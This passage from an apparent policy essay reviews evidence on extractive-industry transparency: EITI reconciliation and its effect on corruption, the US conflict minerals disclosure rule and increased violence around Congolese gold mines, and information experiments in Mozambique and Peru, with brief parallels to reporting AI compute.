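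The administrator asks B for its bank records and finds that $9 million left B's account in late December but reached the treasury in January, so the state counted it in the following year. Another $2 million went to a regional government that nobody had asked to report. No agency can produce a receipt for the remaining $4 million. C had left a $4 million licence fee off its form. After these corrections, the companies' total is $250 million and the state's is $246 million, leaving $4 million, or 1.6%, unexplained.

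The public now knows how much is missing, which company paid it and which agency should have received it. But the same gap could result from a misfiled receipt or a theft. Sovacool and Andrews attribute the discrepancies in Azerbaijan's early reports to rounding and calculation errors in one passage and suggest in another that they implied theft. To find out which it was, somebody needs the power to demand documents and question officials.

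Company A's figures match, but they could still hide the largest loss. Suppose its contract sets a royalty of 10% of sales. It sold ore worth $1.5 billion but declared only $1.2 billion, so it paid $120 million when it owed $150 million. The reconciliation shows no difference because the state received exactly what A paid, but the country has lost $30 million, more than seven times the sum that the reconciliation found missing. Detecting this would require the contract, the quantity of ore and the price. The figures would also match if a minister had granted A its licence cheaply because he secretly owned part of the company.

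Reconciliation therefore works best against fraud in which money leaves a company and never reaches the treasury. It requires two parties that keep separate records and have no reason to agree on a false number. The abandoned American plan to make cloud companies report foreign customers' training runs would have provided such a second record for compute.

### What the standard covers now

EITI's rules originally covered payments and receipts, and critics objected that this left out most of what could go wrong. U4's *EITI and pathways to improve natural resource governance* describes how EITI expanded in the 2010s to cover beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control a company. EITI's 2019 Standard extended disclosure to contracts and environmental impacts. With these additions, a reader can check company A's payments against its contract and see whether an official owns a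 share of it.

Recent reports have also compared countries' figures with foreign trade records. Cameroon reported exporting 22 kilograms of gold in 2023, while the United Arab Emirates recorded importing more than 15 tonnes from Cameroon that year. The discrepancy caused a public debate, and the Ministry of Mines introduced new rules for small-scale gold mining. In Madagascar, a similar comparison suggested that about 10 tonnes of gold may have left the country illegally between 2016 and 2023. A reconciliation of taxes paid and received would probably have missed both cases, because smugglers don't report their payments.

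Governments also publish more of the data themselves instead of waiting for a periodic report. According to EITI, about 37% of the required information came directly from government and company systems in 2025, up from 26% in 2021.

The board launched a new procedure for validating countries in March 2025, and it took effect that July. It divides scores into finer bands and gives extra points for work on issues such as corruption risks and revenue collection. Full validations will happen less often, with a check in between on whether the country has corrected earlier faults. This saves effort for countries that report well, but a country whose reporting deteriorates could wait longer for a full assessment, which makes a rigorous interim check important. The United Kingdom was the first country to go through the new procedure, in November 2025, and scored 87.5 points.

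A validation score measures how well a country follows the disclosure standard, not how honest its government is. In their most recent validations, the Democratic Republic of the Congo was rated "high" and the Netherlands "low", so reading the scores as a ranking of corruption would be misleading.

EITI operates on little money. Its international secretariat had an income of $11.4 million in 2025, the year it lost its American aid funding. In a 2025 review, 66% of the participants who responded said that the national multi-stakeholder groups lacked the resources to deal with substantive issues. The workload also grew as the standard expanded from tax payments to contracts, ownership and emissions, and the people involved often had little capacity to check the information they received.

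### Why corrupt governments sign up

Many governments that volunteer for EITI are perceived to be corrupt. Of the 23 countries that had reached compliance by 2013, 20 scored 40 or less on Transparency International's Corruption Perceptions Index, where 100 means very clean. David-Barrett and Okamura think many governments join to improve their reputation with foreign donors. In their data, a public commitment to EITI brought no significant increase in aid, but aid rose around the time countries became candidates, and rose most around compliance. The compliance result is based on very few countries, and donors may have been rewarding better government in general.

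They also found that large resource revenues made a country more likely to join, but less so if it was also very corrupt, presumably because its leaders had too much to lose. Angola, the original target of Publish What You Pay, had shown no interest in EITI as of 2013 but joined in 2022. Its reports have since described the terms of billions of dollars in Chinese loans that it repays with oil, although confidentiality laws still restrict what it can publish about taxes and other payments.

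This pattern of joining makes EITI hard to evaluate. If governments join when they already intend to reform, comparing them with non-members will make EITI seem responsible for improvements that would have happened anyway. If they join because their reputation is poor and they need aid, the same comparison could make EITI look useless, because its members started with worse problems.

### Whether corruption fell

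Azerbaijan and Liberia were the first two countries to reach compliance, both in 2009. Sovacool and Andrews compared each country's scores on six World Bank governance indicators in the three years before compliance and the three years after. In Azerbaijan, control of corruption and the rule of law improved, while political stability, regulatory quality and government effectiveness declined. In Liberia, political stability, regulatory quality, government effectiveness and the rule of law improved, while control of corruption declined slightly. Sovacool and Andrews stress the declines in their conclusion, which seems too negative for Liberia, where four of the six indicators rose.

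The study has no comparison countries, so it cannot separate the effects of EITI from those of the financial crisis or of Liberia's recovery after fourteen years of civil war. Azerbaijan also began publishing before 2009, with EITI reports going back to 2003, so its "before" years already included several years of disclosure.

In a later, larger study, *Energy Governance, Transnational Rules, and the Resource Curse*, Sovacool, Walter and colleagues (2016) examined the first 16 countries to reach EITI compliance, using World Bank data on governance and economic development from 1996 to 2014. On most measures, these countries did no better during compliance than before it, and they did not outperform other countries. The comparison groups included poor countries and members of OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, according to Hakner (2016), in *Transparency is not a panacea for the resource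 curse, new study finds*. Sovacool and colleagues suggest that the results were weak because EITI has a limited mandate, is voluntary, meets resistance from the parties involved, and relies on a strong civil society that many member countries lack.

David-Barrett and Okamura had found a more favourable result three years earlier. They paired each country that joined with a non-member similar in corruption, resource wealth and location. In the two years after a country committed to EITI, its score on the Corruption Perceptions Index, which then ran from 0 to 10, rose by an average of 0.056, while its partner's fell by 0.085. The difference of 0.141 is small and only marginally statistically significant. Becoming a candidate had a similar effect.

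Fenton Villar's study deals most thoroughly with the question of which countries join EITI. He compared 78 developing countries from 2002, just before governments began committing to EITI, to 2016. Thirty-three had committed, and EITI had judged 21 of those compliant. He measured corruption with the Bayesian Corruption Indicator, which combines 110 survey questions about how corrupt people believe a country to be.

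He used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change among non-members from the change among members, so that a worldwide trend does not count as an effect. Perceived corruption fell by 0.070 standard deviations among non-members and by 0.095 among members, where a standard deviation reflects how widely countries' scores varied in 2002. The difference of 0.025 could easily be due to chance.

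But the two groups had differed a good deal in 2002 in income, aid and perceived corruption, so there was little reason to expect them to follow the same path without EITI. He therefore gave more weight to non-members that resembled members, so that the groups' averages matched. Perceived corruption fell by 0.347 standard deviations more in the committed countries than in the reweighted non-members, and by 0.391 more in the compliant ones. With a difference of 0.347, about 64% of committed countries would be ahead of the average non-member, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

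He also applied both comparisons to 1997 to 2002, before EITI could have had any effect. Members and unweighted non-members were already diverging by a small but statistically significant amount, whereas the reweighted groups showed no significant difference. This is a good reason to prefer the reweighted result.

The result is strongest for compliant countries, but this is weaker evidence that full compliance helps than it appears, because the two estimates differ by only 0.044. Compliant countries were also poorer and more dependent on aid than members as a whole, so they may have had more to gain. Fenton Villar could not find a satisfactory way to match the two groups.

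Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from their choices of measure, period and comparison group. The World Bank rescales its corruption indicator every year and warns against comparing scores across years, which is what a before-and-after study does. The Bayesian indicator keeps a constant scale. Sovacool and colleagues could observe at most about five years of compliance in any country, so a benefit that took longer would barely show in their results. The comparison group seems to matter most, since Fenton Villar finds almost no effect in his data until he reweights that group. When he tried three other corruption indices, most estimates pointed the same way, but they were not consistently significant.

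An average can also hide large differences between countries. Fenton Villar reviews studies that compared individual member countries with a weighted combination of similar non-members. In these studies, perceptions of corruption improved in Zambia after it committed to EITI and marginally in Trinidad and Tobago, but not in Colombia, Guatemala, Honduras or Peru.

All the corruption indices rely on perceptions, which is a problem when governments join EITI partly to improve their reputation. A foreign analyst who hears that a country has joined might rate it as less corrupt even if officials steal as much as before. Fenton Villar points out that scores could also improve because publication corrects an unfairly bad impression, which he regards as a benefit. In O'Neill's terms, trust would be misplaced in the first case and well placed in the second, but both would improve the score.

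### What the evaluations measured about conflict and trust

EITI's supporters have long hoped that it would reduce conflict as well as corruption. They argue that people who suspect officials of stealing mining revenue may turn to boycotts or violence, and that accurate figures give them something to negotiate over instead. Sovacool and Andrews cite, but do not test, claims that EITI has built enough trust for communities, governments and companies to meet peacefully.

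Their closest measure of conflict is one of the World Bank's six indicators, "political stability and absence of violence", which rose in Liberia and fell in Azerbaijan after 2009. It measures perceptions of how likely a government is to be overthrown by violence or other unconstitutional means, so it could miss a fight between villagers and a mining company. Opposite results in only two countries are almost no evidence about whether publication prevents violence.

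Liberia offers some descriptive evidence. Its EITI body took an early report to town meetings that could draw more than 300 people, and it extended reporting to rubber and forestry. According to one account cited by Sovacool and Andrews, this process created a safe place to discuss payments in a country where corruption and distrust had helped cause a civil war. According to the same account, however, nobody was yet better fed or in school because of EITI.

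Public attention then faded. In a 2011 survey by the Liberian EITI and a local media group, only 42% of respondents had heard of the initiative, and most of those had a vague idea of how it worked. Its reports could have led people who hadn't heard of it to trust officials only indirectly, by making officials behave better. The survey measured awareness, which is at most a first step towards trust. Neither Fenton Villar nor David-Barrett and Okamura measured conflict or trust as an outcome, but researchers in Mozambique tested both in an experiment.

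### Nigeria's audits and Azerbaijan's civil society

Nigeria went well beyond the basic reconciliation by commissioning audits of ten earlier years. These found $2.6 billion unaccounted for and many irregularities in how the state had awarded oil licences, according to David-Barrett and Okamura. A source that Fenton Villar cites puts the missing taxes and royalties at nearly $10 billion, so the total depends on what the auditors count. The reconciliation team also found weaknesses in how the tax authorities worked out what companies owed, which is the problem with company A in the example above. The authorities eventually collected more tax.

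The auditors had found a specific fault, and the tax authorities had the legal power to correct it. Politicians had a reason to help because, as one auditor explained, they could take credit for making companies pay. None of this required ordinary Nigerians to read the report, though the process did strengthen a civic movement for open government, which helped bring about a Freedom of Information Act. The case is only an illustration, since Nigeria might have collected some of the tax anyway, and David-Barrett and Okamura do not say how much it recovered.

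They argue that EITI reduces corruption mainly through the multi-stakeholder groups, which give civic organisations access to officials and practice in questioning them. To test this, they divided 28 members by how freely citizens could speak, organise and vote, relative to the country's level of corruption. The half with more freedom improved by 0.15 points on the corruption index in the two years after committing, and the other half declined by 0.04. They do not claim that EITI caused the improvement, but the pattern is consistent with published figures being useful mainly to people who can already put pressure on a government.

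In Liberia, similar findings have led to different results at different times. An audit of 68 concessions (rights to extract resources in a particular area) found that 62 had not complied with the law. The government had not yet acted on the audit when Sovacool and Andrews wrote. More recently, a report identified suspicious transactions involving two state agencies and ArcelorMittal Liberia. The multi-stakeholder group referred them to the country's Anti-Corruption Commission, which led to plans for a full audit in 2026 of all mining payments since 2018, according to EITI. The audit should help establish whether the transactions were improper.

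Azerbaijan shows that a country can report good figures and still have weak accountability. By 2009 its reports no longer showed discrepancies between payments and receipts, and World Bank evaluators later rated its EITI work "highly effective" for oil revenue transparency. Yet the reports typically left out customs duties and companies' social payments. Government and company representatives dominated the multi-stakeholder group, and its 2014 work plan omitted civil society's proposals. The authorities had also imprisoned some activists. In early 2014 the president signed legal changes that required civic organisations to hand over a great deal of information or face fines or closure.

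An activist who found something wrong in the reports would have had to weigh the risk of saying so. Sovacool and Andrews cite critics who thought the president valued EITI mainly for the respectability it gave him abroad. If so, the reports may have increased foreigners' trust in the government while it was making itself harder to hold to account.

A multi-stakeholder group can also fail without any such law. Fenton Villar describes complaints that governments can choose friendly members for the group, and that civic representatives sometimes receive invitations too late to influence the agenda. In Liberia, a dispute within the process kept Publish What You Pay's representatives away from meetings for more than a year. Funding is also a problem. In an April 2025 EITI survey of 123 civic organisations and partners, 27% reported that recent shifts in funding had affected their budgets.

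EITI's board watches for restrictions on civil society, but it can do little about them directly. In June 2025 it called for swift action in Tajikistan so that civic groups could participate fully, and found that Niger needed to restore the conditions for effective oversight after political upheaval. Its most severe sanction is to remove a country from the initiative, as it did in March 2025 with Honduras, whose government had largely stopped taking part. Removal may hurt a government's reputation with donors, but it also ends the process that was supposed to give citizens the figures.

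## The US conflict minerals rule: a disclosure law meant to reduce violence

EITI publishes what mining companies pay to governments. In July 2010 the US Congress applied disclosure to the income that armed groups take from mines in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo. Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mainly about financial regulation, requires companies publicly traded in the US to investigate where certain minerals in their products come from and publish what they find. Congress wanted the rule to reduce violence, and economists have since measured whether it did.

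### What companies have to report

The law covers gold and the "3Ts", which are tin, tantalum and tungsten. Electronics makers use tin in solder and tantalum in the capacitors of phones and computers. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has reported on the rule many times. Its *Conflict Minerals* (2024), the last of the required reports, describes how companies comply.

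The company first decides whether any of the four minerals is necessary to a product it makes. If so, it asks its suppliers where the mineral came from. If their answers give it reason to think the mineral may have come from Congo or an adjoining country, and not from scrap, it must trace the supply chain, try to find out whether the trade benefited armed groups, and publish a longer report. Otherwise, it only has to file a short form. Companies could therefore avoid paperwork and embarrassment by buying minerals from other countries.

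The SEC, which wrote the detailed rule, originally required companies to list products "not found to be 'DRC conflict free'". A federal appeals court held that this violated the companies' right to free speech. Since April 2014 companies have not had to label their products, and they need an independent audit only if they choose to call a product conflict free. In 2017 SEC staff also said they would not recommend action against companies that left out the tracing work. According to Mondaq's *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Due June 1 2026*, that policy was still in effect this year, although companies had to file the basic form.

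### The intended route from report to armed group

An armed group that controls a mine can charge the miners for access and tax the ore they dig. Traders carry the ore to an exporter, who sells it to a smelter, and the metal then passes through several component makers before it reaches a company that files with the SEC. Congress hoped that customers and investors would read the reports and shun companies whose metal had funded armed groups. Those companies would then demand conflict-free metal, smelters would refuse ore they could not trace, and armed groups would lose the income that pays for weapons and fighters.

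The premise that mines pay for fighting has good support. Berman, Couttenier and colleagues (2017), in *This mine is mine!*, divided Africa into squares of about 55 kilometres a side and matched 14 minerals with records of violence from 1997 to 2010. They tracked how violence in each mining area changed with world mineral prices, over which local militias have little influence. A large price rise (one standard deviation) increased the chance of violence in a mining square in a given year from 16.9% to 22.5%. When a rebel group captured a mining area, it also fought more elsewhere the following year. Its activity tripled, by a calculation the economists call very rough.

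Berman and colleagues also looked at company conduct. Price rises led to more violence mainly where foreign companies owned the mines, but the effect was weaker where more of those companies belonged to the International Council on Mining and Metals, a network that promotes responsible practice. This is poor evidence that transparency reduces violence, because membership involves much more than publishing information. They also point out that areas where members operate were about half as prone to conflict even before the network existed, so companies in calmer places may have been more willing to join.

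Their results for EITI compliance and for a scheme that certifies minerals from Africa's Great Lakes region are similarly tentative. Both were associated with less violence overall but not with fewer battles. The data end in 2010, a year after the first African country complied with EITI, and cover only a few months of section 1502.

### Buyers left before the first report

Companies did not wait for readers to respond. Most of the important changes came years before anyone had published a report.

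| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2010 | Section 1502 becomes law |
| September 2010 to March 2011 | Congo's president, Joseph Kabila, bans small-scale mining in three eastern provinces |
| 2011 | Two coalitions of electronics companies announce that they have stopped buying from smelters that cannot show their ore is free of links to the conflict |
| August 2012 | The SEC adopts its rule |
| 2014 | Companies file their first reports |

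The coalitions included Apple, HP, Dell, Microsoft, Motorola and Nokia. Their decision led the Malaysia Smelting Corporation, which had bought up to 80% of eastern Congo's tin, to stop buying there. Stoop, Verpoorten and van der Windt (2018) explain in *More legislation, more violence?* that companies could easily find other sources because Congo supplied a tiny fraction of the world's tin, tungsten and gold, and about 15% of its tantalum ore. Documenting a supply chain was slow, expensive and uncertain, and a company that tried might still have to publish bad news.

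Suppose a phone maker could either pay $500,000 to trace its Congolese tin or pay $20,000 more a year for tin from somewhere else. It would have little reason to trace. If it switched suppliers, it would truthfully report that its tin did not come from Congo, and a customer might take this as a sign of good conduct without learning what had happened at the Congolese mine.

Up to 16% of Congo's population depended on artisanal mining, which uses hand tools and little capital. Official exports of the 3Ts fell sharply between 2010 and 2012. Those figures omit smuggled ore, but satellite images also showed forest clearance slowing around 3T mines and not around gold mines. Some Chinese buyers, whom the law did not cover, kept buying at a very large discount.

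### What happened to the violence

Parker and Vadheim (2017), in *Resource Cursed or Policy Cursed?*, made the first rigorous estimate of the law's effect on violence. Using records of 659 artisanal mining sites and of violent events from 2004 to 2012, they compared the territories that the law and the mining ban targeted with other territories in eastern Congo, before and after July 2010. A territory is an administrative area about the size of an American county. According to Stoop and colleagues, Parker and Vadheim found that the chance that an armed group looted civilians rose by at least 143%, and that battles became more likely in territories with gold.

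To explain this, Parker and Vadheim use the economist Mancur Olson's idea of a "stationary bandit". Suppose an armed group takes $20,000 a month from the miners at a tin mine. The group has a reason to keep rival bandits away and to leave the miners enough to keep working. If the buyers disappear and its monthly income falls to $2,000, a raid on the nearby villages that yields $5,000 becomes attractive, even if the villagers flee and can never be taxed again. The group might also attack whoever holds the nearest gold mine, because gold still sells.

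A study covering only the first two and a half years after the law might have measured the harm of adjusting to it but missed later benefits. Stoop and colleagues therefore extended the data to 2015 and used a much larger survey of 2,282 mining sites, including remote ones that earlier survey teams had not reached. They compared 27 affected territories with 43 others.

By 2015 the increase was concentrated around gold mines. Every ten additional gold mines in an affected territory raised the monthly chance of a battle by 1.2 percentage points. The average affected territory had about 47 gold mines, which implies an increase of 5.6 points, or 44% of the pre-law monthly chance of 12.7%. The same calculation gives increases of 51% for looting and 28% for other violence against civilians. Looting was slightly less common where there were more 3T mines, but this result is only marginally significant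 and appears in only one version of the model. Stoop and colleagues add that miners had also moved from the 3Ts to gold, so each person who stayed may have been no safer.

Later studies have mostly reached the same conclusion about gold. A 2023 study by Jeffrey Bloem, summarised by GAO, found that the probability of conflict roughly doubled through 2016. It also found signs that 3T mines employed fewer people, and Bloem suggests that unemployed miners had more reason to join armed groups.

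Rockmore, Rudstein and colleagues extended the analysis to 2022 in *The Dodd-Frank Act's Persistent Effect on Violence* (2026). In affected territories with an average number of gold mines, violent events became 69% more likely and battles 102% more likely. They found no significant effect around 3T mines. All four researchers work for the federal government, and their data, period and method closely match those in GAO's report. The report reached the same conclusions, so I would count the two as one piece of evidence. The SEC disputed some of GAO's findings and methods. GAO made adjustments and says they did not materially change the results.

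The studies disagree mainly about the 3Ts. Using data from 2010 to 2019, Baik and colleagues (2024) found that violence fell in territories with 3T mines and rose in those with gold. One check by Rockmore and colleagues may support this. When they group territories by number of mines, the coefficients for 3T mines are negative in all four groups and significant in two, although their text describes those two as having more violence. A modest fall in violence around 3T mines is therefore quite possible, and would fit the finding by Berman and colleagues that less valuable minerals attract less fighting, but it would not have offset the rise around gold mines.

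### The ban, the gold price and the rebellions

Kabila's mining ban began less than two months after the law passed and covered 22 of the 27 affected territories. Parker and Vadheim's 2014 draft of *Resource Cursed or Policy Cursed?* treats the ban and the American law together as policies that could backfire, and their effects in the first months would be very hard to separate. But the ban lasted only six months, and the increase around gold mines persisted for years. The ban may have started the move to gold, but it can hardly explain why buyers stayed away after it ended. It also may not have been separate from the American law. Officially it was a response to conflict minerals, but some scholars think the government used that as a pretext for removing informal miners from land it had promised to industrial companies.

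The average price of gold, adjusted for inflation, also rose from $326 an ounce in 2004 to $1,160 in 2015. Evidence from the rest of Africa suggests that this alone would have increased fighting. Both Stoop and colleagues and Rockmore and colleagues control for the world price of each mineral in the territories that produce it, and they still find that conflict increased after the law.

I find the rebellions harder to dismiss. The armed group M23, allegedly with Rwandan support, captured the capital of North Kivu province in 2012 and returned in 2021. Other groups formed or grew stronger from 2017. All of North Kivu belongs to the affected area, so a war with its own political causes could look like an effect of the law. The studies control for anything that affects all of eastern Congo in the same month and for permanent differences between territories, but these controls don't cover a new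 rebellion in one province. Such a rebellion would produce the pattern around gold only if the fighting happened to concentrate in the territories with the most gold mines. That is possible, so the exact percentages are less certain than they look, especially for the later years.

Armed groups probably moved to gold because of the boycott. Gold is easy to carry, melt and smuggle, while 3T ore comes with rock that can help identify its origin. Most Congolese gold also goes to jewellery markets in the Middle East and Asia, which the American rule does not cover. In a 2023 survey that GAO cites, armed groups, army units or criminal networks interfered at 55% of artisanal gold sites and 35% of 3T sites.

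### What the companies could find out

In 2023, the tenth year of reporting, 1,017 companies filed. GAO examined a random sample of 100, so its percentages could be off by up to ten points. About 94% had tried to trace their minerals. Of those, 62% could not establish whether the minerals came from Congo or its neighbours. Only 15% said they could tell whether armed groups had benefited, and all of them reported that the groups had not.

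A company may have around 1,000 suppliers across many tiers, some of which ignore its questions or answer for all their products at once. Smelters are the best place to check because relatively few of them process these minerals, but they treat the origin of their ore as a commercial secret. Some auditors therefore give companies a combined list of every country that supplies the smelters in their programme. A reader who wanted to avoid paying for violence could learn very little from the resulting company report. Most reports were also not independently checked, since only seven of the 1,017 companies submitted an audit.

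The rule changed how the industry works. Companies and trade associations set up schemes that put ore from approved mines in sealed, tagged bags. A 2020 study found that households near participating mines reported less interference by undisciplined soldiers, and a 2017 State Department cable credited the schemes with reducing the presence of armed groups around tin, tantalum and tungsten mines. But smugglers have used the tags to pass off other ore as approved, and by December 2023 the checks had collapsed in one territory of North Kivu, where armed groups widely interfered with mining.

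### Publication and boycott

Violence in the affected territories began to rise relative to other territories in 2010, and Rockmore and colleagues see no jump in 2014, when companies filed their first reports. The harm therefore very likely came from what companies did once they expected to have to publish, rather than from people reading the reports.

The effect of the reports themselves is much harder to measure. Baik and colleagues come closest because they start from 2014. Rockmore and colleagues object that this compares two periods after the law had already changed behaviour. That is a fair criticism if the study is meant to test the whole law, but 2014 is the right date for testing publication alone. However, the boycott may have been easing by then, the tagging schemes were spreading, and a new monitoring project that began in 2017 was recording attacks that earlier sources would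 have missed. Any of these could explain the fall in violence around 3T mines. None of this research measured whether consumers, investors or Congolese civilians trusted the companies more.

The American factories that promised to cut toxic emissions had also acted early. The easiest way for them to look better was to emit less, which was roughly the law's purpose. The easiest option for a phone maker was to stop buying minerals from Congo, and the people this harmed had no part in writing or reading the report. Section 1502 shows that the easiest response to a disclosure rule may be one that lawmakers never wanted, though it doesn't show that disclosure usually causes violence.

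AI rules could prompt the same response. If cloud companies had to report foreign customers who train large models, as the abandoned US plan proposed, some might refuse all customers from certain countries because that would cost less than checking them. Those customers could then rent chips from a provider that doesn't report its customers, much as armed groups turned to gold.

The political argument over section 1502 now concerns American interests as much as Congolese ones. In a letter to President Trump on 2 June 2026, the House Financial Services Committee (2026) blamed the rule for helping to drive American and allied firms out of the region and leaving influence there to China. Repeal would give companies one less reason to avoid the region, but also one less reason to check who controls the mines. Stoop and colleagues argue that lawmakers should have consulted local people first and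 supported mining communities while the trade adjusted. If the tagging schemes had been working at more mines before companies faced the prospect of reporting, more buyers might have found it cheaper to stay and check their sources than to leave.

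## Experiments on information, conflict and trust

The studies of EITI and section 1502 had to estimate what would have happened without disclosure. A randomised experiment largely avoids this problem because researchers choose at random who receives the information. Researchers have run such experiments in Mozambique and Peru, and with students in the Netherlands and South Korea, and then measured violence, protest or trust.

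### A gas discovery in Mozambique

From 2010, companies found about 130 trillion cubic feet of natural gas in the Rovuma Basin, in Mozambique's northern province of Cabo Delgado, where 45% of people live in poverty. Armand, Coutts and colleagues (2020), in *Does Information Break the Political Resource Curse?*, tested whether telling people about the discovery could counteract the corruption and violence that often follow such discoveries. The figures below come from their 2018 working paper of the same title, which describes the design in detail.

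They sorted communities into blocks of four similar ones and let chance decide which campaign each received.

| Communities | Who received the information |
|---|---|
| 55 | Nobody |
| 50 | The local leader only |
| 51 | The leader and citizens |
| 50 | The leader and citizens, who also met to discuss how to spend the revenue |

In the last group, committees of about ten citizens set priorities for spending the future gas money, and the leader received the results. The leaders were village or neighbourhood chiefs, who settle disputes, allocate land and have a say in who gets aid and jobs. Communities usually elect them, though the ruling party can strongly influence the choice.

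The campaign ran in March and April 2017. Its sponsors included the provincial government, Mozambique's EITI body, a farmers' union and the national Christian and Islamic councils, and all of them approved the content. It explained what natural resources are, since many communities had no such concept, and what legal rights people have when companies extract them. It then described the plans for the gas and stressed the revenue and jobs the province could expect. Because many residents could not read, trained facilitators explained this in the local language, three actors performed a play about a family discussing the news, and a leaflet presented the main points mostly in pictures.

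Leaders are unlikely to admit to corruption in a survey, so the researchers gave them small opportunities for it. Each leader received 400 meticais (about $6) to buy food for a community meeting, and the researchers later checked what the food had cost. Where there had been no campaign, 47% of leaders kept some of the money, and the average portion kept was 23%. Informing only the leader raised these figures by 28 and 15 percentage points. Where citizens were informed too, the effect was smaller and may have been zero.

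Leaders also received eight zinc roofing sheets to use for the community's benefit. Informing citizens made the leader and other local elites 24 percentage points less likely to decide alone what to do with them. But by the final visit people had used only 22% of the sheets, mostly for private purposes, and the groups did not clearly differ in how they used them.

In communities where the campaign informed only the leader, citizens were 8 to 9 percentage points more likely to have contacted the leader recently. In an auction, they put slightly more of their money towards a meeting with the district administrator and less towards training in poultry farming. Armand and colleagues interpret this as a search for favours. Citizens in these communities were no more likely to have heard of the discovery than those in communities without a campaign, where 68% had, so the leaders seem to have kept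 the news largely to themselves. Awareness rose by 25 percentage points where the campaign reached citizens directly.

Leaders may have taken more because the coming windfall made their position more valuable. Armand and colleagues also suggest that being singled out may have made the leaders feel entitled. The experiment can't separate the two explanations.

The leaders-only result is a reason for caution about reporting only to regulators, but the parallel is loose. Knowing how many operations a model took to train doesn't let an official divert any of that computing power. An official who learned privately where a developer planned to build a data centre would be closer to the position of the Mozambican chiefs, because they could buy land there.

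### What happened to mobilisation, trust and violence

To measure mobilisation, the researchers offered to add 50% to whatever a community raised for a project it chose, up to a limit. In communities without a campaign, 22% of those surveyed had contributed. Informing citizens raised this share by 16 percentage points. The extra discussion committees increased a combined index of mobilisation by 0.21 standard deviations but had no clear effect on capture, trust or violence.

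The effects on trust were much smaller. Informing citizens raised their trust in leaders they knew personally by 2% of the scale. That trust had little room to rise, since people in the comparison communities already averaged 2.9 out of 3. Informing only the leader lowered average trust in neighbours, officials and others by about as much.

The researchers also had people play a trust game with real money. Each citizen received 100 meticais and decided how much to send to the leader. The researchers tripled the amount sent, and the leader decided how much to return. Citizens sent about 40 meticais on average, and neither campaign changed this significantly, even though informed citizens said they trusted their leaders slightly more.

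Armand and colleagues measured violence with a survey and two databases of violent events. In the survey, 18% of people in the comparison communities reported violence in the previous three months, which could include theft, property damage and verbal abuse as well as physical attacks. Informing citizens lowered this share by 4 to 5 percentage points. The databases were GDELT, which software compiles from news reports, and ACLED, whose staff check each entry. In the year after the campaign, 9% of comparison communities had an event in GDELT within 5 kilometres. Informing citizens reduced the chance of an event by 5 or 6 percentage points, depending on whether the researchers included ACLED.

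The reduction of 5 or 6 points is more than half, but it represents very few places. Nine per cent of 55 communities is five, and 5 or 6 points among 101 communities is about five or six. The effect disappears when the researchers count events within 10 kilometres. The GDELT measure also appears to include some protests, so it does not isolate violence.

Armand and colleagues measured dozens of outcomes, some of which would look significant by chance, so they also applied a stricter test that corrects for this. Under that test, the results for leaders' misuse of meeting money and the increases in awareness and contributions remained significant. The reduction in recorded events did not, and the survey result did only when they controlled for people's answers before the campaign. When they combined the outcomes into indices, the effect on violence was borderline. The evidence that private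 information encouraged capture is therefore much stronger than the evidence that public information reduced violence, although the published abstract presents both without these qualifications.

### The insurgency and the limits of the campaign

An armed insurgency began in northern Mozambique in October 2017, according to Stemmet's *Addressing the Resource Curse in Northern Mozambique*. The final survey was under way at the time, and the event data run until April 2018, so the experiment covers the insurgency's first months. Because the groups were chosen at random, the fighting could not systematically favour one over another. But with so few events, the chance location of the first attacks could have affected the results a good deal.

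The researchers had left out the area around the town of Palma, the centre of the gas project, to avoid places with recent violence linked to the discovery. Their results therefore provide little evidence about the place where tension over the gas was probably highest. Insurgents seized Palma in March 2021, and Stemmet reports that the conflict had by then displaced nearly 700,000 people in three provinces. In August 2022 alone, ACLED's *Cabo Ligado Monthly* (2022) recorded 58 events of organised political violence and 63 deaths in Cabo Delgado, across eight districts that had all been in the experiment.

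This doesn't prove that the campaign failed. It reached ordinary citizens in about a hundred communities, in a province of 1.8 million people, and nobody could expect it to stop an armed movement. Information may help a village settle its own quarrels without making it any safer from an organised attack. But the experiment isn't evidence that information prevents civil war.

It also ended too early to show what happened to people's expectations. Among people who knew about the gas, 69% expected their household to benefit, and informing citizens raised that share by 7 points. If people stayed calm because they hoped to share in the wealth, a failure to deliver jobs and revenue could later have made them angrier than if they had never heard the promise.

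None of the four groups received the information only as a publication. When a village hears an explanation, watches a play and discusses both, people learn some facts and also learn that their neighbours know them. That common knowledge may be what restrained the leaders. A report on a ministry's website would have reached few people in these villages, and a leader could have assumed that nobody had read it.

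### Civic workshops in Peru

Giving citizens more information had a less welcome result in Piura, an oil- and gas-producing region of northern Peru. The political scientist Renard Sexton ran a randomised experiment there in 2016 and published the results in *The Unintended Effects of Bottom-Up Accountability* (2022). The details here come from his 2017 draft, *The Perverse Effects of Civic Education*.

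Peru's central government passes part of its tax revenue from mining, oil and gas to district governments, which are supposed to spend it on things like roads and schools. Many leave much of it unspent. In the year before the experiment, Piura's districts spent between 40% and 100% of their budgets, with an average of 78%. Spending the money takes effort and competent staff, because a mayor must get each project through several stages of approval at the finance ministry, using a notoriously difficult computer system.

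Between elections, citizens can put pressure on a mayor mainly by ranking proposed projects at annual meetings, starting a recall, or protesting. The mayor doesn't have to follow the ranking. To start a recall, citizens must buy a kit of forms for about $35 and collect signatures from a quarter of the district's voters. The mayor loses office if more than half of the valid votes favour removal.

Sexton's partners held half-day workshops in 40 of 80 villages, chosen at random. A video explained where the resource money came from, how the budget meetings and recalls worked, and where to look up a district's spending online. A discussion followed. Anyone could attend, but the organisers tried to invite village leaders in particular. Facilitators were told not to encourage a recall or side with or against the government. Enumerators then surveyed 643 leaders in 77 villages. Only 31% of leaders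 in the chosen villages had attended, so Sexton used the random assignment to estimate the effect of attending.

| Among village leaders | Without a workshop | Estimated change from attending |
|---|---|---|
| Took part in the budget meetings | 86% | −33 points |
| Supported protest against the local government | 68% | +21 points |
| Were satisfied with the mayor | 57% | −29 points |
| Trusted the budget process | 81% | −23 points |
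| Trusted the recall process | 97% | no significant change |

Many leaders did not answer every question, partly because enumerators skipped questions about processes that a leader could not define. The result on attendance, for example, is based on 397 leaders. Sexton found no sign that the gaps in the data differed between the two groups of villages, but he can't rule out some bias.

Interviews showed that many leaders had overestimated how far the budget votes bound the mayor. Taking part required at least three day-long journeys over six weeks. A leader who learned that the vote was only advisory, and that anyone could check the spending online, had good reason to stay home. But if every leader stayed home, no one would question the mayor in person.

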